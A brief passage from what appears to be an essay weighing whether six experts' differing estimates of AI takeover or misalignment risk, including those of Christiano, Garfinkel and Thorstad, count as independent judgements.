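The six who declined don't all seem to be following one source. Christiano's estimate of an AI takeover is more than four times Garfinkel's estimate of the risk from misaligned AI, and Christiano accepts many arguments that Garfinkel finds weak. Thorstad disputes a premise about the goals AI would have, while Christiano expects people to learn from experiments and get help from AI. They may still share assumptions that neither has noticed, so counting six separate judgements is probably too generous. But to get back even to 36%, the outsider would have to treat five of the judgements as merely repeating the sixth, and there is no good evidence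 for that.
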